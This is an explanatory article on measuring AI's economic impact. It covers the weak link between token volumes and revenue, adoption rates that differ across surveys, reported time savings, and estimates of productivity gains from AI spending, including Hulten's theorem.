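Suppose a provider sells 1 trillion tokens a month at an average of $5 per million and earns $5 million. Later it sells 10 trillion a month at $1 per million and earns $10 million. Token volume has risen tenfold but revenue has only doubled, so someone who assumed revenue had grown as fast as token volume would overestimate it fivefold.

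The average price per token depends on which tokens customers buy, so it can change even when list prices don't. Vantage estimated in late November 2026 that GPT-6 Luna accounted for 49% of OpenAI's tokens on OpenRouter but 1.9% of its revenue there. OpenAI's revenue per token was therefore about 50 times as high on its other models. If Luna's traffic doubled and nothing else changed, OpenAI's tokens on OpenRouter would rise by 49% and its revenue there by about 2%.

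Subscriptions further weaken the link between token volume and revenue. Someone who pays $20 a month and uses 10 million tokens pays $2 per million. If the same person starts running agents and uses 100 million, the price per million drops to 20 cents and the provider's revenue doesn't change.

A rough calculation puts average revenue in China at only about 20 cents per million tokens. On Wu and Ho's figures, the country's six leading AI firms earn around $10 billion a year from AI. China uses 140 trillion tokens a day, or about 51 quadrillion a year. The revenue and token figures have different dates and cover different sets of firms, so the true average could easily be half or double this estimate. Even double would be far below the roughly $5 per million that OpenAI's models other than Luna seem to earn on OpenRouter.

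List prices per token for existing models fell by only about 7% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, according to the 21,024 posted prices collected in Zhu's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026). The average price of the benchmarked models on sale rose slightly, because new and better models entered at prices close to those of the models they replaced. Some cuts were larger, such as OpenAI's 20% to 80% cuts for GPT-5.6 (Latent Space, *GPT 5.6 price cut by 20%-80%*). After an 80% cut, customers must buy five times as many tokens to keep revenue level. But Zhu's data suggest that where tokens grew much faster than revenue in 2025 and early 2026, the cause was more often free use, caching, discounts or a shift to cheap models than cuts in list prices.

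### Why tokens can grow faster than useful work

*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) notes that reasoning models use substantially more tokens per task than models that answer immediately. If a firm switches its customer-service chatbot to a reasoning model, its token count may multiply while the number of customers served stays the same. Some of the extra tokens improve the answers, but it is hard for outsiders to tell how many because the reasoning is hidden.

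A language model keeps no memory between calls, so an agent typically resends the whole history of the task at every step. If each step adds 1,000 tokens to the history, the model processes 1,000 input tokens at the first step, 2,000 at the second and 20,000 at the twentieth, for a total of 210,000. A task with 40 steps takes 820,000, almost four times as many, because the total grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

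Actual traffic shows rereading on this scale. The agents in *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (2026) read about four tokens for every one they wrote. For GPT-6 Luna on OpenRouter, the ratio is 24 to one, and 78% of the input comes from the cache. So of every 100 tokens counted in Luna's total there, about 75 are text that OpenAI's systems had already processed, 21 are new input and 4 are output.

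Some tokens come from features that run without a user requesting them, such as AI Overviews, the summaries above Google's search results. Google includes these in its total, so showing them for more searches can add trillions of tokens without any change in what people set out to do. The Decoder argued in 2025 that Google's total mostly reflects computing effort, not real use or practical value. This criticism is fair for the total across all products but weaker for the API series. If anything, it overstates how well token counts measure computing, because the computing resources used per token vary greatly with the length of the context and the number of requests that share a chip.

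Free use is different because people choose it. The Gemini app passed 1 billion monthly users in October 2026, and presumably most of them pay nothing. Their token use is evidence that they find the app worth their time, but it doesn't measure what they would pay for it.

Finally, models differ in how many tokens they use for the same job. When customers switch from a concise model to a wordy one for the same work, token volume rises.

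### Why tokens can understate growth

A better model does more with each token. If an old model needs three attempts to fix a bug and a new one needs a single attempt of the same length, token use falls by two-thirds even though the customer gets the same repaired program. Providers' token totals, like their revenue, also leave out the use of models that people download and run on their own machines.

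The size of this effect is hard to measure directly, so researchers usually estimate how fast the price of a fixed level of ability falls. The best-known recent estimate, from Epoch AI, is a 13-fold fall per year, according to *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026).

Epoch AI tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on each of five benchmarks, covering mathematics, science and games of skill, over three years. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. Because it is the cost of running the test, it reflects savings from using fewer tokens as well as from lower token prices.

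Roodman and Bye give the example of a 75% score on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology. OpenAI's o3 reached it in January 2025 for about 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached it for 0.04 cents, which they calculate as a 725-fold drop. That is about 80-fold a year, far above the average but consistent with their finding that costs fall fastest just after a model first reaches a score, at 75-fold a year, and slow to 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up. The rate also depends on the kind of task, ranging from 7–10-fold a year for game-based puzzles to 16–19-fold for mathematics.

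Roodman and Bye call benchmarks an imperfect proxy for AI's market cost. The decline can also be uneven. TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) reports that costs on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, barely moved between 2025 and 2026 and then dropped sharply in the middle of 2026. Developers may also train models on questions that resemble the benchmarks, which would make cheap models look more capable than they are. Zhu found signs consistent with this in six of the nine benchmarks that one of his tests could check.

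Two readers raised further objections under the article. Nils Lehr asked whether prices were falling partly because investors cover AI companies' losses. Subsidies can lower prices, but they don't explain well why prices keep falling this fast. A company that starts selling at half its costs halves its prices only once. To explain a 13-fold fall every year, the subsidy would have to grow enormously each year. Anthropic, one of the two main sellers, had only a small operating loss in the third quarter, which rules out anything like that in its case. Mira objected that the full cost of a finished job, including retries and the checking that Frey stresses, must fall more slowly. This seems right, and it matters more for the economy. If a model's fees are $1 of a $10 job and the rest is a person's time, a 13-fold fall in the fees cuts the cost of the job by only about 9%.

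Other estimates differ widely, mostly because they measure different things.

| Estimate | What it follows | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu | Posted price per token across the market, at constant capability | 1.7-fold (40%) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Price of a given benchmark score | 5- to 10-fold |
| Roodman and Bye | Cheapest way to reach a score on five benchmarks | 13-fold |
| CatalystNeuro | Cost per task at a given level of ability | about 30-fold |

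Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, and Epoch AI both look for a low price at a fixed standard. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* covers only the year to August 2026. Zhu instead averages over all models on sale, including many that are far from the cheapest for what they can do. His 95% interval for the annual price decline runs from about 10% to 59%. Half of the fall came in two months of 2025 when important models appeared, and his index did not fall between January and July 2026. He also found no firm evidence of a decline in the cost per completed task. But his token counts per task come from a single measurement in mid-2026 and cover only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's frontier of cheapest models, so he says he can't use them to test Epoch AI's result.

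The 13-fold figure is too high for judging how much useful work a token total represents. It applies to a buyer who wants exactly last year's ability and always switches to the cheapest model that has it. Many buyers pay for the newest model instead, and some stay with an old one out of habit. Zhu's 1.7-fold figure is closer to the improvement in a typical token, though it too rests on benchmark scores. Statisticians measuring AI output at constant quality would have to choose a figure in this range, and their choice would largely determine the result.

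Because revenue is price times quantity, a 13-fold fall in the price of a task increases spending on it only if people buy more than 13 times as much. CatalystNeuro expects that they will, and calls this the Jevons paradox, after the nineteenth-century observation that more efficient steam engines increased Britain's use of coal.

The supply of computing limits how far token volumes can grow. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an estimate by Jason Li that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. Google's API traffic grew at almost the same rate as agent capacity. The match may be a coincidence, but we would expect it if providers were selling nearly all their capacity.

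### Token targets at work

In June 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the "token leader" on his staff used about 100 billion tokens a month and that someone outside the company used even more, according to Axios' *Sam Altman dishes on OpenAI's top token user* (2026). A person reading 250 words a minute, day and night, would get through only about 14 million tokens a month, so almost all of this text passes between programs without anyone reading it. In January, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that OpenAI's finance chief had put the company's running cost at under $1 per million tokens, so one such employee uses up to $100,000 of computing a month.

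A manager might rank staff by the number of tokens they use to find out who has adopted AI. Heavy use is a fair sign of adoption as long as people run a model only when they have a use for it, but a ranking or quota gives them other reasons to run it. Under Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, a measure that tracks something well tends to stop doing so once people are rewarded for the measure.

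Token counts are unusually easy to inflate. In the earlier example, an agent that takes 40 steps in one conversation reads 820,000 tokens. If its user starts a fresh conversation halfway through, the same 40 steps need only 420,000. This saves money, often with no loss of quality, but lowers the user's place in the ranking. Someone who wants to rank higher can run the same task five times and discard four of the results.

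Padding of this kind inflates revenue as well as token totals, because the employer pays for the extra tokens. That expense also limits how long the padding can last. Altman acknowledged on the same occasion that cost had become a "huge issue", and a firm worried about its AI bill has good reason to reward economical use instead.

AI companies also have a reason to raise their token totals, because they present them to investors as a sign of success. Google has announced that nearly 350 customers each process more than 100 billion tokens, and Microsoft has announced that more than 250 are on course to process over 1 trillion a year. A company can raise its total by adding an automatic summary to a page that people already visit, and investors will see a rise much like the one that new customers would produce.

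A small number of extreme users would be enough to distort the figures. A thousand people who each used as many tokens as OpenAI's top user would use 100 trillion tokens a month, more than a third of what OpenAI's entire API handled in October 2025.

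## How many people and firms use AI, and how much

About 25% of American firms used AI in late October 2026, according to US Census Bureau data reproduced in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) reports that nearly nine in ten managers surveyed worldwide by the consultancy McKinsey that May and June said their organizations used AI regularly. Both figures can be right, because an adoption rate depends on who answers, what counts as use and how the surveyors weight the answers. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) notes that recent estimates differ by more than a factor of ten.

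### Why adoption rates differ

The Census Bureau surveys about 200,000 firms every two weeks, and roughly 20,000 reply. Until November 2025 it asked whether the firm had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". A factory whose accountants used a chatbot could reasonably answer no. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok 2026) reports that the share answering yes rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025. The Bureau then began asking about AI "in any of its business functions", and the rate jumped to about 18%. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen 2026) finds that, among five large industries, the rate jumped most in manufacturing, by 159%, and least in professional services, by 47%, presumably because much of what professional services firms sell is office work.

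The wording changed again in October 2026, when an executive order led the Bureau to ask about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that the term refers to AI (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). The new term seems to have made little difference to the rate, which was 24.6% in the last round with the old wording, then 24.2% and 25.0% in the next two.

Weighting by employment matters because most firms are small but most people work at large ones. Suppose an economy has ten firms, nine with 5 employees each and one with 455. If only the large firm uses AI, and half of its employees use it, then 10% of firms use AI, 91% of employees work at a firm that uses it, and about 46% of employees use it themselves.

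Allen compares three American surveys of AI use. At the end of 2025, the Census Bureau found that 18% of firms used AI. In the Real-Time Population Survey, an online survey of working-age adults, 41% of workers used generative AI for their jobs. The Atlanta Fed's survey of executives implied that 78% of the labour force worked at firms that used AI. Allen thinks that differences in sampling and weighting are probably the main reason for the gaps.

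Differences in weighting can explain only part of the gap between the Census Bureau and the Atlanta Fed. When a Census working paper, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), weights the Bureau's answers by employment, the rate rises from 18% to 32%, which is 46 points below the Atlanta Fed's 78%. Even among firms with at least 250 employees, only about 41% reported using AI in autumn 2026, by Willison's calculation, so no choice of weights could bring the Census figure near the Atlanta Fed's. Much of the rest of the gap probably comes from who answers and how they understand the question. The Atlanta Fed asks senior executives, who know more about their firms but may feel pressure to report that they use AI, as Allen suggests. About one in ten Census respondents say they don't know whether their firm uses it.

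Some adoption figures come from unrepresentative samples. Over a third of McKinsey's respondents work at organizations with more than $1 billion in revenue. Ramp, a company that handles other firms' spending, found that 55.9% of the businesses on its platform paid for AI in September 2026. Benaich points out that payment data miss firms that use only free tools and include subscriptions that hardly anyone uses. In Goldman Sachs' *Ninety-three percent report positive business impact*, 76% of small businesses say they use AI, more than three times the Census rate for firms with fewer than five employees. Goldman surveyed owners through its own network for small businesses, and those owners may well be keener on new tools than most.

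Surveys of workers give different figures again. In the latest Real-Time Population Survey results, published in Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, 45.2% of employed adults aged 18 to 64 said they used generative AI for their job in the second quarter of 2026. The St. Louis Fed's *Does generative AI save time at work?* puts the share who had used it for work in the past week lower, at 39.2%. The polling company Gallup's February figures vary widely with how often a worker must use AI to be counted: 50% use any AI in their work, 28% use it at least a few times a week and 13% use it daily, according to Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce* (2026).

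Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, found that 20% of EU firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% a year earlier. Eurostat leaves out the smallest firms and asks about a list of specific technologies, so its figure is not directly comparable with the American rate.

AI companies' own figures are usually counts of users. ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users in February 2026, according to *Adopted faster than any technology in history*, an online essay. That would be about 11% of the world's population, but one person can have several accounts. The companies also report national use in different ways. *The Jagged Global Economy* (Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) had to work with Anthropic's figures for Claude use per 100,000 working-age people, OpenAI's ranking of countries and Microsoft's figures for the percentage of working-age people who use AI.

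| Source | Period | What it counts | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, from Kent Applied | Late October 2026 | US firms that used AI in the last two weeks | 25% |
| *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* | November 2025 to January 2026 | US firms that used AI, weighted by employment | 32% |
| Eurostat | 2025 | EU firms with at least ten employees | 20% |
| Ramp, from Benaich | September 2026 | Businesses on Ramp that paid for AI that month | 56% |
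| Yotzov and colleagues | November 2025 to January 2026 | Firms in four countries, according to their executives | 69% |
| Atlanta Fed, from Allen | November 2025 | US labour force at firms that use AI | 78% |
| McKinsey, from Benaich | May and June 2026 | Respondents whose organization regularly uses AI | Nearly 90% |
| Bick and colleagues | Second quarter of 2026 | US workers who use generative AI for their job | 45% |
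| St. Louis Fed | Second quarter of 2026 | US workers who used it for their job last week | 39% |
| Gallup, from Tech Newsday | February 2026 | US workers who use AI daily in their work | 13% |
| OpenAI, from *Adopted faster than any technology in history* | February 2026 | Weekly users of ChatGPT worldwide | 900 million |

A single series with constant wording shows growth more reliably than any comparison across the table. The Census rate of AI use rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, an increase of about 40%. The combined revenue run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic more than quadrupled over roughly the same period, which was possible because existing customers were spending far more.

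### The claim of record speed

Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) call the speed of AI adoption unprecedented in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*. Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024) provide the main evidence for this in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*. They modelled their questions on those a US government survey asked about computers in 1984, and counted the years from each technology's first mass-market product.

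| Technology | Starting point | Adults using it at home or work | Workers using it for their job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal computer (PC) | IBM PC, 1981 | 20% after three years | 25% after three years |
| Internet | Opening to commercial traffic, 1995 | 20% after two years | No separate figure |
| Generative AI | ChatGPT, November 2022 | 45% after two years | 31% after two years, 45% after three and a half |

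The comparison depends on the starting points. Small computers had been on sale since 1977 and web browsers since the early 1990s, so the dates in the table make adoption of the older technologies look faster than it was. But writing tools built on OpenAI's GPT-3 were also on sale by 2021, before ChatGPT. AI would still be ahead among adults overall if all three starting points were moved back.

At work, AI's lead over the PC was small at first. In a working paper, Bick and colleagues put work use of AI at 26% in late 2024 and concluded that AI had spread as fast as the PC. The current version of their data gives 31% to 33% for the same months. That revision of a few percentage points was enough to change the conclusion, and *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, the version of the paper published in *Management Science* in 2026, describes work adoption as faster than the PC's. The 1984 figure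 for computers also overstates PC use, because the question covered computers of any kind, including terminals for the mainframes that many employers had installed before 1981.

Since then, AI use has grown clearly faster than computer use did. Later rounds of the government survey put computer use at work at roughly 37% in 1989 and a little under half in 1993, twelve years after the IBM PC came out. Generative AI reached 45% in three and a half years, so the claim of record speed holds up for how many people use the technology.

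A given adoption rate is much weaker evidence of economic importance for AI than for PCs or the internet, because starting to use AI takes so little money or effort. The cheapest IBM PC cost $1,565 in 1981, well over $5,000 in today's money. Getting online in the 1990s required a modem and a contract with an internet provider. ChatGPT has a free version, runs on phones and computers that people already own, and takes no training. A firm that bought PCs in 1984 must have expected each to be worth thousands of dollars, while a worker who tries a chatbot only has to expect it to be worth a few minutes.

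Free access also helps explain why use spread faster at home than at work. Another possible reason is that firms have costs that a free account does not remove. Appel and colleagues found that models often need information scattered around a company before they can do complex work, and collecting it may require expensive changes to the firm's data systems. With AI, many of the costs come after a firm already counts as an adopter, whereas a firm buying its first computers paid much of the cost before anyone could use them.

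### How much people use it

Between November 2025 and January 2026, Yotzov and colleagues put the same questions to nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. Central banks helped recruit the respondents, most of whom were chief executives, chief financial officers or senior finance managers. On average across the four countries, 69% of firms used AI, most commonly to generate text. Larger, more productive and higher-paying firms used it more, and older firms used it less.

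More than two-thirds of the executives used AI themselves in a typical week, but for an average of 1.5 hours, which is just under 4% of a 40-hour week. More than 90% reported that AI had no effect on employment at their firms over the past three years, and 89% reported no effect on labour productivity, defined as sales per employee.

The Census Bureau found a similar result for employment in a much larger sample. In its survey of late 2025 and early 2026, 95.7% of firms said AI had not changed their total employment in the previous six months, while 2.3% reported an increase and 2.0% a decrease. But most of the firms did not use AI, so these results are weaker evidence of AI's effects than the executives' answers.

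Executives who answered "no effect" may have missed a small one. A firm's sales per employee can move by several percent a year because of prices, orders or staff turnover, so an executive could hardly notice if AI had added half a percent over three years. An effect that small at every firm would still matter for the whole economy. The survey is good evidence that AI had not changed most firms dramatically by the start of 2026, but weak evidence about whether it had produced gains of 1% or less. The survey also predates most of that year's surge in spending on coding agents.

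The same executives expected larger effects over the next three years. On average, they predicted that AI would raise productivity at their firms by 1.4%, raise output by 0.8% and reduce employment by 0.7%. American executives predicted a productivity gain of 2.25%, or about 0.7% a year, about a third of the recent growth rate of US output per hour. US employees expected AI to increase employment at their firms by 0.5%.

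It is unclear how far to trust these forecasts. Firms have become better at predicting their own use of AI, according to a Bureau of Economic Analysis study that TechInformed describes. In the third quarter of 2023, they expected the share of firms using AI to grow by more than 25% in six months, but it grew by 14%. In late 2025, just over 20% expected to be using AI within six months, and about 21% were. But firms largely decide for themselves whether to use AI, while their productivity three years from now also depends on how good the models become and what their competitors do.

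Firms that use AI also tend to use it in limited ways. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 57% of them use it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. Two-thirds of users have AI help people with tasks but never take a task over completely.

Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, found a similar pattern among workers, which they call "widespread but shallow". They showed each respondent the ten most important tasks of their occupation and asked which ones they did and which ones they used AI for. More than 20% of workers used AI in four out of five occupations, but more than 70% used it in only one out of six. AI use did not reach 70% for any task. So even people who do nearly the same work often differ in whether they use AI.

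One explanation they offer is that learning to use AI takes some effort at first, and people who have made that effort for one task then find other uses. Experienced users in their data do apply it to more tasks. If this is right, use per user should grow over time even if few new people start. The St. Louis Fed's figures show a small increase in use per user. AI assisted 4.1% of all work hours in late 2024 and 6.3% in the second quarter of 2026. Spread across only the people who had used AI in the past week, those hours rose from about 14.5% of their working time to about 16%.

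### What usage logs add

AI companies can measure their customers' use directly, without relying on anyone's memory. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studied ChatGPT Enterprise, the version that OpenAI sells to large organizations. ChatGPT wrote about seven times as many tokens for these customers in March 2026 as in June 2025. For organizations that had joined by June 2025, it wrote nearly four times as many, so they accounted for about half of the total increase.

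By this measure, use deepened much faster than the survey of workers shows. Part of the difference comes from the samples, since ChatGPT Enterprise customers have chosen to pay for a company-wide service. Chatterji and colleagues find that the American public companies among them are larger and spend more on research than other public companies. Token counts can also rise much faster than the time people spend using AI, for example when people start asking for longer documents.

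In the Enterprise data, early-career workers send many more messages than senior staff, and marketing and communications workers send more than executives do. An executive who uses AI for an hour and a half a week may therefore misjudge how much the rest of the firm uses it. Writing, communication and summarizing information are the most common uses. The study covers only one product and leaves out personal accounts and the API. OpenAI employed or paid all five of its authors, so an outside study of the same records would be useful.

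Chat logs are less reliable for working out which jobs use AI. Bick and colleagues compared their survey with task data from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, and no two of the four sources correlated above 0.4. The main reason seems to be that the companies classify conversations by their content, usually without knowing the user's occupation. If a lawyer asks a chatbot to tighten a contract, the classifier will probably label the chat as editing. More than 15% of OpenAI's chats fall under "Edit written materials or documents", but only 2.4% of workers have an occupation that officially includes this task. Researchers who use chat logs to estimate each occupation's exposure to AI may therefore be counting many lawyers and analysts as editors.

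Estimates of how deeply occupations use AI vary even more. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (Somerstep, Guha and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt Anthropic's index from public chats and found that 0.4% of occupations used AI for at least three-quarters of their tasks. Anthropic's own earlier estimate was about 4%. The public chats are fewer and involve older models, so the lower figure is probably out of date, but by either estimate few occupations used AI that extensively.

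Survey respondents may not remember how long they used a chatbot, and Somerstep and colleagues cite evidence that workers under-report their use. But usage logs contain no information about people who never use AI, so neither source can replace the other.

### From time saved to productivity

A simple formula connects adoption and intensity with productivity:

share of all work hours saved = share of workers who use AI × share of their hours spent with it × hours saved per hour of use

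Suppose half of all workers use AI for 4% of their working time and save half an hour for each hour of use. AI then saves 1% of all working time (50% × 4% × 0.5). In a 40-hour week, each user spends 1.6 hours with AI and saves 48 minutes, which is an average of 24 minutes across all workers, including those who don't use AI.

Bick, Blandin and Deming, in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, directly estimate the share of work hours that AI saves. They ask people who used AI for work in the previous week how many more hours the same work would have taken without it. In the second quarter of 2026, the answers implied savings of 2.17% of all work hours. Combining this with the St. Louis Fed's figures for the same quarter splits the total into three factors: 39.2% of workers used AI, they used it for about 16.1% of their work hours, and they saved 0.344 hours, or roughly 20 minutes,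 per hour of use.

Other surveys of AI users differ on how much time AI saves. OpenAI surveyed 9,000 employees at about 100 organizations, and many reported saving 40 to 60 minutes a day (Kumaresan, 2026, *OpenAI Survey Shows Major Productivity Surge Among Customers*), or 3.3 to 5 hours over a five-day week. Bick and colleagues' figures imply about 2.2 hours a week for people who had used AI in the past week. In a survey of knowledge workers in Britain and North America, 68% of AI users saved four hours or less (EMARKETER, *Most employees using AI are saving less than half a workday*). OpenAI's higher figure is plausible for office staff at organizations that have invested in AI, but too high for the average user.

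In their working paper, Bick and colleagues used a standard model of production to estimate that saving 1.4% of hours could raise productivity by a smaller amount, 1.1%. At the same ratio, saving 2.17% of hours could raise productivity by about 1.7%.

This gain is the total built up over more than three years, compared with a world without generative AI. Only increases in the savings add to productivity growth. The share of hours saved rose from 1.81% to 2.17% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, which at the same ratio adds about 0.3 percentage points to that year's growth. A contribution of this size would be hard to see in the national figures even if workers used every saved hour to produce more.

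Most of the increase in the share of hours saved so far has come from new users. Between late 2024 and spring 2026, that share rose by 54% and the share of workers using AI for their job rose by 46%, so savings per user grew by only about 5%. In the second quarter of 2026, when Anthropic's revenue grew by 144%, the share of hours saved rose only from 2.16% to 2.17%.

One reason may be that respondents choose from brackets, the highest of which is more than four hours saved a week. A programmer whose agents save 20 hours a week therefore gives the same answer as a colleague who saves five. If 1% of all workers each saved 20 hours a week, they would save 0.5% of all work hours, but the survey would record only about a quarter of that if it counted the top bracket as five hours. Such heavy users account for much of the recent growth in AI revenue, so the survey may be undercounting the largest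 gains.

But output may also rise by less than the saved hours suggest. The simplest reason is that workers may keep the time for themselves. If an analyst finishes a report by three o'clock and spends the rest of the afternoon on personal messages, the firm still records eight hours and one report. The analyst is better off, but measured productivity doesn't change.

Some of the time reported as saved in the survey is time people would not have spent without AI. For example, a manager might use AI to write a 20-page background paper that would otherwise have taken two days. Without AI, the manager might have written two pages, or nothing. Respondents estimate how long the same work would have taken without AI, so the full two days count as saved, even if nobody needed the longer paper.

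AI can also shift work to other people. A user who saves an hour on a draft can report that in a survey, but the colleague who spends 40 minutes correcting it may not know that AI was involved. In Glean's *Work AI Index* (2026), a survey of 6,000 digital workers, 75% say AI makes them more productive. Glean, which sells workplace AI, also describes mostly invisible human labour that supports the use of AI.

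The formula can also err in the other direction, because it counts only the hours people spend using AI. Appel and colleagues found in 2025 that 77% of business use of Claude through the API was automation, in which the user hands over a task with little back-and-forth. When a company's software sends thousands of invoices to a model overnight, employees may not think of this as using AI, so a survey of workers may not capture any of the time it saves.

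## How much value a dollar of AI revenue implies

In August 2026, customers were paying OpenAI and Anthropic almost $10 billion a month. You and Bye call such spending "a real-world handle on the usefulness of today's AI". Using this revenue to estimate AI's effect on the economy requires estimating first how much customers gain from what they buy, and then how much the country as a whole gains.

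### Revenue as a floor on expected value

An accounting firm that keeps paying $1,000 a month for AI presumably expects at least that much benefit each month in hours saved or extra work sold. If the same is true of other customers, total revenue is a rough lower limit on the value they expect from AI. Economists call this an argument from willingness to pay.

The argument assumes that buyers know what they are getting. Repeat purchases are much better evidence of value than first ones, because a firm that keeps renewing has seen results that a new customer can only guess at. The argument also assumes that buyers spend their own money. An employee with an unlimited company account, or a start-up spending its investors' cash, may keep using a tool that is worth less than it costs.

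AI customers keep buying, and Anthropic's customers from a year earlier had raised their spending about ninefold. Their spending is better evidence of value because many of them chose to stay when they could have left at short notice.

Even when the assumptions hold, the price is a lower bound only on the value to the buyer, and that value could be much higher. A firm keeps buying AI until another dollar's worth would bring in only about a dollar, but the first dollars it spent may have brought in ten each.

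### From spending to output

Let s be spending on AI as a share of GDP, and v the average value in dollars that each dollar of spending yields. The net gain, as a share of GDP, is

net gain = s × (v − 1)

The formula subtracts one because the engineers, chips and electricity behind a dollar of AI could have produced about a dollar's worth of something else. If v is 1, there is no net gain. If s is 0.4%, a gain of 1% of GDP requires v − 1 to be 2.5, so each dollar spent on AI has to yield $3.50 of value.

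The right value of s is uncertain. Business Engineer's *The Shape of The AI Economy*, which summarizes research by Exponential View, puts generative AI revenue in mid-2026 at 0.42% of US GDP, compared with 9.4% for the whole information technology sector. The 0.42% figure appears to divide worldwide revenue by US GDP, which would overstate the US share, but revenue has grown since. The late-August estimate of close to $200 billion a year is about 0.6% of US GDP and 0.17% of world GDP. If American customers supplied two-thirds of that revenue, their spending would be about 0.4% of US GDP.

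The last row of the table shows a much larger industry. *The economics of AI scale*, an analysis by the asset manager PIMCO, considers a scenario in which 4.9 billion monthly users each bring in $20 a month. The industry's revenue would then be about $1.2 trillion a year, equal to about 4% of US GDP.

| AI spending as a share of GDP | Gain if v = 1.5 | v = 2 | v = 3.5 | v = 5 | v = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
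| 0.17% (world) | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.7% | 1.5% |
| 0.4% (US, two-thirds of revenue) | 0.2% | 0.4% | 1.0% | 1.6% | 3.6% |
| 0.6% (US, all revenue) | 0.3% | 0.6% | 1.5% | 2.4% | 5.4% |
| 4% (PIMCO's hypothetical) | 2% | 4% | 10% | 16% | 36% |

These are gains in level, so only a rise in s adds to a year's growth. According to *The State of the AI Economy*, another summary of Exponential View's research, the industry's revenue had been growing by about 35% a quarter for over a year. At that rate revenue grows about 3.3-fold a year, so a US share of 0.4% now would have been about 0.12% a year earlier. That increase would add 0.7 percentage points to a year's growth at v = 3.5. At v = 10 it would add 2.5 points, more than the entire 2.1% rise in US output per hour. So either v is well below 10 or much of the value has not reached measured output.

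Bick and colleagues' survey of time savings gives another way to estimate v. The savings that workers reported could raise productivity by about 1.7%. If American spending on AI is 0.4% of GDP, that implies a v of a little over 5. This is probably too high, because some of the reported savings came from free tools and workers may not have used all the saved time to produce more.

A third estimate comes from how customers respond to prices. If they would buy almost as much AI at twice the price, it must be worth far more to them than they pay. *The State of the AI Economy* reports that each 10% fall in token prices raises usage by 12% to 18%, which implies a price elasticity of demand, e, of between about 1.08 and 1.57. If e were the same at every price, v would equal e ÷ (e − 1), which is between 2.8 and 14. The v of 3.5 needed for a 1% gain corresponds to an elasticity of 1.4, near the middle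 of the elasticity range. But nobody has observed demand at prices many times higher than today's, and some of the extra usage may have come from better models rather than lower prices. A v of 3.5 is therefore plausible, but this method can't estimate v precisely.

### Hulten's theorem

Economists who forecast AI's effect on productivity usually start from Hulten's theorem, a result that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. For a single sector it says roughly that

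growth in economy-wide TFP ≈ (sector's sales ÷ GDP) × the sector's own productivity growth

Suppose electricity companies have sales equal to 2% of GDP and find a way to generate the same power with 10% fewer resources. This frees resources worth 10% of 2%, or 0.2% of GDP, for other uses. The calculation uses the companies' total sales rather than their value added because they save on the fuel and equipment they buy as well as on their own labour and capital.

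Epoch AI estimated that the price of a given AI ability falls 13-fold a year, which is a logarithmic rate of ln 13, or about 2.56. Naively applying the theorem by multiplying this rate by a sales share of 0.4% would give about 1 percentage point of TFP growth a year, which would be enormous for such a small industry.

This calculation is too generous. Few customers buy the way Epoch AI's figure assumes, and if prices across the whole market fall 1.7-fold a year, as Zhu estimates, the contribution drops to about 0.2 points. Part of any price fall also comes from lower profit margins, as competitors catch up with the first company to offer a capability. Lower margins move money from sellers to buyers without saving resources.

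The theorem is also reliable only for small changes, and a 13-fold fall in price is large. If customers wanted only the AI work they bought last year, they could save at most what they spent on it, which was 0.4% of GDP. A 13-fold price cut would save them 12/13 of that, or 0.37% of GDP. It would also shrink the sector's sales to 0.03% of GDP, so another cut of the same size would save almost nothing. For a gain of a full percentage point every year, customers would have to buy 13 times as much AI work at the old level of ability each year as the year before, so that spending on it never fell as a share of GDP.

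Some customers do buy much more AI when prices fall, but other parts of their work limit how much they can use. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) calls these parts weak links. In his example, computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people must still decide which matrix to invert. He argues that growth will speed up only after AI has automated the vast majority of these links.

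The calculation leaves out an important source of value, which is abilities that nobody could buy a year ago. For example, the first coding agent that can finish a day's work has no earlier price to compare with. Much of the revenue growth in 2026 seems to have come from such abilities.

### One formula, two forecasts

Hulten's theorem gives much larger numbers when applied to the work AI helps with instead of to the AI industry. *AI and productivity* (2025), a blog post, quotes an example by the economists Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek. If AI made cognitive workers 30% more productive on average, and cognitive work were 60% of the economy's value added, output would rise by 18%. The weight is 60% instead of 0.4% because it covers everything cognitive workers produce. The two methods overlap, so adding their results would count some gains twice.

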